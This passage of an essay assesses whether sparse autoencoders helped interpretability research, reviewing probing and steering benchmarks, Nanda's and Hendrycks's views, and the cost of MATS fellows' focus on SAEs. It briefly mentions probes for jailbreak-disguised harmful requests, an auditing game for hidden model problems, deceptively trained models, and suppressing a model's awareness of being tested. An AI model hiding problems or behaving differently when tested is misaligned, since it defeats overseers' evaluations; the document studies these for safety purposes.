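A good candidate for the simpler tool was already in use at MATS. In the same discussion as Marks, someone who had been at MATS in 2023 said their group had compared several ways of finding meaningful directions in a model. The group got good results by averaging the activations for each of two classes and subtracting one average from the other. The result appeared only as a figure in a paper on another subject, and the group did not test SAEs, which were just becoming known. A year and a half later, the same method beat SAEs in a large benchmark.

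The bet was therefore reasonable, but fellows could have begun testing SAEs against simple methods much sooner.

### Detecting concepts under difficult conditions

Probing means training a simple classifier on a model's activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues expected SAEs to help probing most when the training data was poor. A classifier trained on a few meaningful SAE features has fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns in a small dataset than one trained on thousands of raw activation values.

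They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task they took Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token and ran them through a Gemma Scope SAE. They kept the 16 or 128 entries whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then trained a logistic regression on them. The competing methods, which included ordinary logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network, used the raw activations.

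The main comparison simulated having to choose one of several methods before seeing the test results. The team chose whichever method did best on separate validation data, recorded its test score, and repeated this with SAE probes added to the options. The score was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

In a hypothetical case, logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. A researcher who chooses by validation score would pick the SAE probe, so adding it as an option lowers the final test score from 0.89 to 0.87. Looking at the test scores before choosing would hide this drop, because the researcher would then keep logistic regression.

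With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The team then made the tasks harder in four ways.

| Difficulty | What the team changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | positive examples made up 5% to 95% of the data | no average gain from adding SAE probes |
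| Label noise | up to half of the training labels flipped | no advantage over logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | 8 tasks with altered test texts, such as translations | SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression |

One failure under distribution shift was easy to explain. An entry for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 after the team translated them into French, because it did not activate on the French phrase at all.

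Some apparent successes disappeared when the team improved the competing methods. Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each entry's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, SAE probes won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% when they used only the last token. They then let the ordinary probes use the whole text too, and the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

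SAEs also led the team to labelling errors in a well-known grammar dataset, where a feature for ungrammatical text kept activating on sentences labelled as correct. Logistic regression found the same errors. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by the two lead authors, Subhash and Josh, says the work was still considerably easier with SAEs because sites such as Neuronpedia already existed. Some of the practical value of SAEs therefore came from the tools built around them.

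A commenter on the post objected that even a perfect SAE might fail this test, because a complicated concept could be a mixture of hundreds of simple features, so a probe restricted to 16 or 128 entries would miss part of it. The commenter also pointed out that the team had used one layer for every task, although a concept might be clearer at another. Someone replied accepting the point about layers in principle, but doubted that using other layers would make a big difference.

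### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team wanted a task that people outside interpretability would care about, so Smith and colleagues trained probes to recognise harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks (texts designed to get round a model's safety training). They trained the probes on about 4,000 examples. Another 3,850 examples came from different datasets, with jailbreaks that the probes had not seen. Some of these examples were harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding sentence in capital letters.

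Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. No single SAE entry could fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 entries fitted it and did well on similar examples, but was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, with no limit on the number of entries, and it too did worse than a probe on the original activations. This partly answers the objection about perfect SAEs, because the result came from the SAEs discarding information about harmful intent, not from restricting the probe to a few entries.

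The experiment was slightly unfair to SAEs, because the team had used them to find accidental differences between its harmful and harmless examples, such as brackets at the end, and had then removed those differences. Without that step, the ordinary probes might have learned to look for brackets.

### Steering a model towards a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs could detect a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and steer a model's answers towards it. It used two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models and drew 500 concepts for each layer from the published labels of Gemma Scope entries.

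A language model rated every steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero, so an answer that repeats "bridge" endlessly scores zero even though it mentions the concept.

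| Method | Detection (AUC, maximum 1) | Steering (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking the model in words) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of further training) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a new method from the *AxBench* team) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, entry chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, entry chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
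| LAT (a method from representation engineering) | 0.712 | 0.127 |

Using labelled examples to choose the entry greatly improved detection, so unreliable automatic labels caused much of the problem there, but it did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues accepted that poor labels explained at least part of the SAEs' weak performance, since the labels often described particular words and missed more abstract ideas.

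Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed this up with a better way to select and label dictionary entries. Their SAEs came close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark, which suggests that *AxBench* had underestimated SAEs. But LoRA itself was well behind prompting in the original results. Their procedure also needs supervision, and part of the appeal of SAEs is that they learn their dictionary without labels.

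### Better scores on the usual measures

Many fellows had worked on improving SAE designs, usually by making reconstruction more accurate with the same number of active entries. SAEBench tested whether such gains also improved SAEs in other ways. Besides reconstruction, it measures how well entries match known concepts, how easily a language model can describe them, and whether they keep separate concepts apart.

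The usual reconstruction measure is loss recovered:

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

Here H is the language model's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss when researchers replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss when they set those activations to zero. If the losses are 3.0, 3.2 and 5.0, the SAE recovers (3.2 − 5.0) / (3.0 − 5.0) = 90% of the loss.

One test of separation starts with a classifier that has learned to predict people's professions partly from their gender. Researchers remove a few entries connected with gender and measure whether the classifier predicts professions more accurately. In another test, they try to make a model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language Parisians speak.

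Karvonen and colleagues found that better reconstruction did not reliably improve results on the other measures. Gated SAEs, for example, recovered more of the loss than p-annealing but had more trouble with absorption, in which a specific entry leaves gaps in a general one. The success of Matryoshka SAEs shows that work on design had some value, but researchers who looked only at reconstruction would probably have rejected them. On several of the benchmark's practical tasks, methods without SAEs did better than any of the SAEs.

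Kantamneni and colleagues also compared designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer ones did slightly better at probing, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four modern designs on synthetic data, where researchers know the true features. Three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. In 2022, Conjecture had recovered almost all the true features of its own synthetic data. The data and designs differed, but the newer result shows that the early success did not carry over to every plausible test.

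Fellows did some of the most damaging tests. Kantamneni and colleagues describe their paper as MATS work, and MATS's entry for it lists Joshua Engels as the fellow. *SAEBench* was also a MATS project. Google DeepMind's own staff ran its test, and Stanford researchers led *AxBench*. Open Philanthropy, which had helped fund the surge, also paid for part of *AxBench*.

### Finding concepts nobody specified

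In all the tests of detection and steering, researchers started with a concept and used the SAE to detect it or steer with it. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better at finding concepts nobody has specified. They give the example of a researcher who wants to know why some news headlines get more clicks. An SAE trained on headlines produces a list of entries, and the researcher looks for those that predict clicks. These might represent protests, economic inequality or instructions. The researcher already understood these concepts but did not know which ones predicted clicks.

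A probe cannot produce such a list, because someone has to choose in advance what it detects. Peng and colleagues think this explains why SAEs did badly in some studies and well in others. A reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, which is a disadvantage in detecting something already known but matters less when researchers don't yet know what to look for.

The distinction is convincing, but it does not show that SAEs are the best tool for discovery. Marks mentions an "auditing game" in which researchers look for a hidden problem in a model. SAEs seemed useful there until ordinary semantic search of the training data also proved effective. Another participant in the discussion was unsure whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that require neither access to a model's activations nor extensive training.

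Marks sees more promise in a third kind of task. Researchers sometimes know what they want to remove from a model but have no data that isolates it. Suppose every professor in a dataset is a man and every nurse is a woman. A classifier trained on it could rely on gender, and no example in the data would reveal the mistake. With an SAE, a person can read the entries, find those about gender and remove them. But deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on the same task, which made Marks less confident that the SAE method would succeed on harder ones. Someone also asked him whether researchers could usually just collect the missing data.

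agarriga goes further and calls the reaction against SAEs "an overcorrection". The post describes them as the best attempt so far to identify a model's concepts, and suggests several ways to improve them. It also admits that SAEs explain only about 80% of the variance in activations and did not help with the author's own research. The argument therefore relies mainly on future improvements.

### How people use SAEs in 2026

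By 2026, SAEs had become one exploratory tool among several. Social scientists can use them to suggest explanations, and biologists and language researchers continue to use them. Marks and others in his discussion compare SAEs to clustering, which sorts data into groups that may be useful without being the only correct ones. Finding useful groups is a much less ambitious goal than listing all of a model's concepts.

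The laboratories had already begun to use SAEs this way in 2025. Google DeepMind's team kept SAEs for jobs such as checking datasets, and turned to other subjects, including models trained to be deceptive and models that reason before answering. It also saw linear probes as a way to monitor advanced models with little computation. Anthropic's researchers used transcoders, a close relative of SAEs, to trace how a model adds numbers or plans a line of poetry. Researchers can include the part of the activations that the features do not explain as a separate error term.

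Published papers do not reliably show how often the companies use SAEs on their newest models in late 2026, because the companies may never publish their routine internal checks. Some uses of SAEs have survived, but they do not show that SAEs have become a standard safeguard.

### Nanda's change of view

Nanda had been among the method's strongest supporters, so his change of mind carries some weight. He said in the discussion with Marks that the harmful-request experiment was only one of his reasons. Several other practical tests had also failed, and researchers kept finding defects in SAEs, such as absorption and missing features. The few successes seemed contrived or involved only discovery, and he thought good uses should be easier to find if the method were as powerful as people had hoped.

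Smith, Nanda and their colleagues speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested in SAEs". They had thought the large investment made most sense if SAEs were going to transform the rest of interpretability, which now looked unlikely.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes" and described them as simple, boring and effective. Nanda (2025) then announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that his team would now choose problems that mattered for safety and use whatever method worked. A simple steering vector, for example, had worked best for suppressing a model's awareness that someone was testing it.

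Marks gives the best answer to Nanda. He argues that the probing tests did not measure what he had hoped SAEs would provide, since even a complete and accurate dictionary might not make a classifier generalise better. On this view, there was never much reason to expect interpretability to win on the task the team chose. Nanda accepted that the choice of tasks could have been better, but replied that a method said to find a model's concepts should at least have come close on harmful intent. The size of the gap and the information missing from the reconstructions both support Nanda.

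A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected more generally that nobody could have predicted the practical effects of Newton's or Darwin's work. This is a good reason for some people to keep studying SAEs without immediate results, but a weaker reason to give the topic to many newcomers at once, since they have ten weeks to produce something and may need a publication to stay in the field.

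### Hendrycks's criticism

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, thinks the mistake extended far beyond SAEs. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) rejects the assumption that researchers can understand a large model by studying its parts. A model's operations may not rest on a neat set of concepts that people can understand, which would explain why SAEs disappointed. *SAE vs. RepE*, a forum post about the essay, quotes its conclusion that "the returns from interpretability have been roughly nonexistent" despite a decade of substantial effort.

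The essay recommends more work on representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns spread across many neurons. Hendrycks has worked on this approach himself. According to the essay, it has made models more honest and more resistant to attack.

In *AxBench*, LAT, a method associated with representation engineering, scored slightly lower than SAEs at steering. Two other methods, ReFT-r1 and taking the difference between class averages, did better. Both also work with whole patterns of activations, so the benchmark does not refute the approach. But it does show that switching from SAEs to representation engineering would not by itself have led fellows to a method that worked.

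Hendrycks and Hiscott also draw a conclusion about all of mechanistic interpretability from evidence partly about SAEs. The newsletter version of their essay says that Google DeepMind gave mechanistic interpretability a lower priority, while the version on the AI Frontiers website correctly says that it gave SAEs a lower priority. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts, a co-author of *AxBench*, lists cases in which interpretability helped people build better models. In one, the inventors of a 2013 method for examining image networks used it to design a more accurate network. None of the cases depends on SAEs, so they are better evidence for the value of the wider field than for the fellows' choice of topic.

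Marks accepts part of the criticism. He thinks people should lower their opinion of interpretability in general when simple prompting or an ordinary classifier does a job better than an SAE, since the job may not have required interpretability.

### What the concentration gained and cost

The direct cost of the early bet was small. At $22,400 a place, Nanda's ten winter fellows cost about $224,000. Stipends for his training phase brought the total to roughly $340,000, excluding mentors' time, though some of that money paid for work on other subjects. In return, the field got Joseph Bloom's dictionaries and code, along with several people who could train and test SAEs.

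The training was useful beyond SAEs, because researchers who learn to distrust attractive results can apply that skill to any topic. Kantamneni and Engels wrote that they had wanted SAEs to win, and that promising results kept misleading them until they tried harder to find a strong competing method.

The negative results were valuable too, but they did not come especially quickly. Kantamneni and colleagues published theirs 16 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, and knew of only two earlier papers with negative results on practical tasks. By then, many researchers had spent a year improving reconstruction scores that turned out to be a poor guide to usefulness. Their test needed SAEs trained on a capable model, and Gemma Scope came out only in August 2024. But fellows could have tried a smaller version of the test on GPT-2 in early 2024, using Bloom's dictionaries.

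Crowding also led to duplication. Two groups trained SAEs on attention layers in the same winter, and two published Matryoshka designs in the same month. Some duplication is useful because it checks whether a result holds up, but it becomes wasteful when people make the same choices for the same reasons. A commenter on *SAE vs. RepE* listed applying SAEs to one more model or field, with nothing to compare them against, as one of the less interesting kinds of work.

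Each additional project on the same question is worth less than the one before. If each project independently had a 20% chance of discovering whether SAEs are useful in practice, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Ten more projects would raise it to about 99%. If those ten worked on a different question with the same odds, they would have about an 89% chance of answering it. Real projects are less independent than this, because fellows in one stream share a mentor, tools and assumptions, so the benefit of adding more could be even smaller.

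Other agendas probably lost people, though it is unclear how many. Mechanistic interpretability took a larger share of the winter cohort than MATS wanted, while agent foundations had about five fellows. But an SAE enthusiast moved to agent foundations would not necessarily have done good work there. A better comparison is with nearby subjects that needed similar skills, such as probes, steering and tests of simple methods. The 2023 participants who subtracted class averages had a useful result in one of these areas, but it got little attention while SAEs became popular.

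On balance, assigning one or two streams to SAEs in the winter of 2023–24 was a good use of fellows. The case for continuing at a similar level through the second half of 2024 is much weaker. By then, three companies were training SAEs that fellows could not match, and researchers still had little evidence that better reconstruction made SAEs more useful. More of the later fellows should have compared SAEs with simple methods or worked on those methods instead.

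### What fellows' later careers could add

This judgement could change if SAE projects turned out to be unusually good training. A fellow whose paper had little lasting value might still have become an excellent safety researcher by working on it. Well-known examples, such as Hoagy Cunningham's move to Anthropic, cannot settle whether the projects were good training, because people remember the fellows who did well.

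A useful study would follow everyone who worked on SAEs in the 2023 and 2024 cohorts, including those who published nothing. It would compare them with fellows from the same cohorts who had similar experience but worked on probes, evaluations or control. Two years after the programme, the people running the study could check which fellows still worked on AI safety, what they worked on and whether others used their results.

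Fellows who changed topic after March 2025 would be the most informative cases. If they moved easily to monitoring, evaluations or other work on model internals, the concentration would have done little lasting harm, since the field would have gained researchers with general skills. If many left AI safety, or stayed with SAEs only because they knew little else, the cost would be much higher than $340,000. The study would also need to record when fellows switched, because one who switched in 2026 had spent perhaps two more years on SAEs than one who switched straight after the programme.
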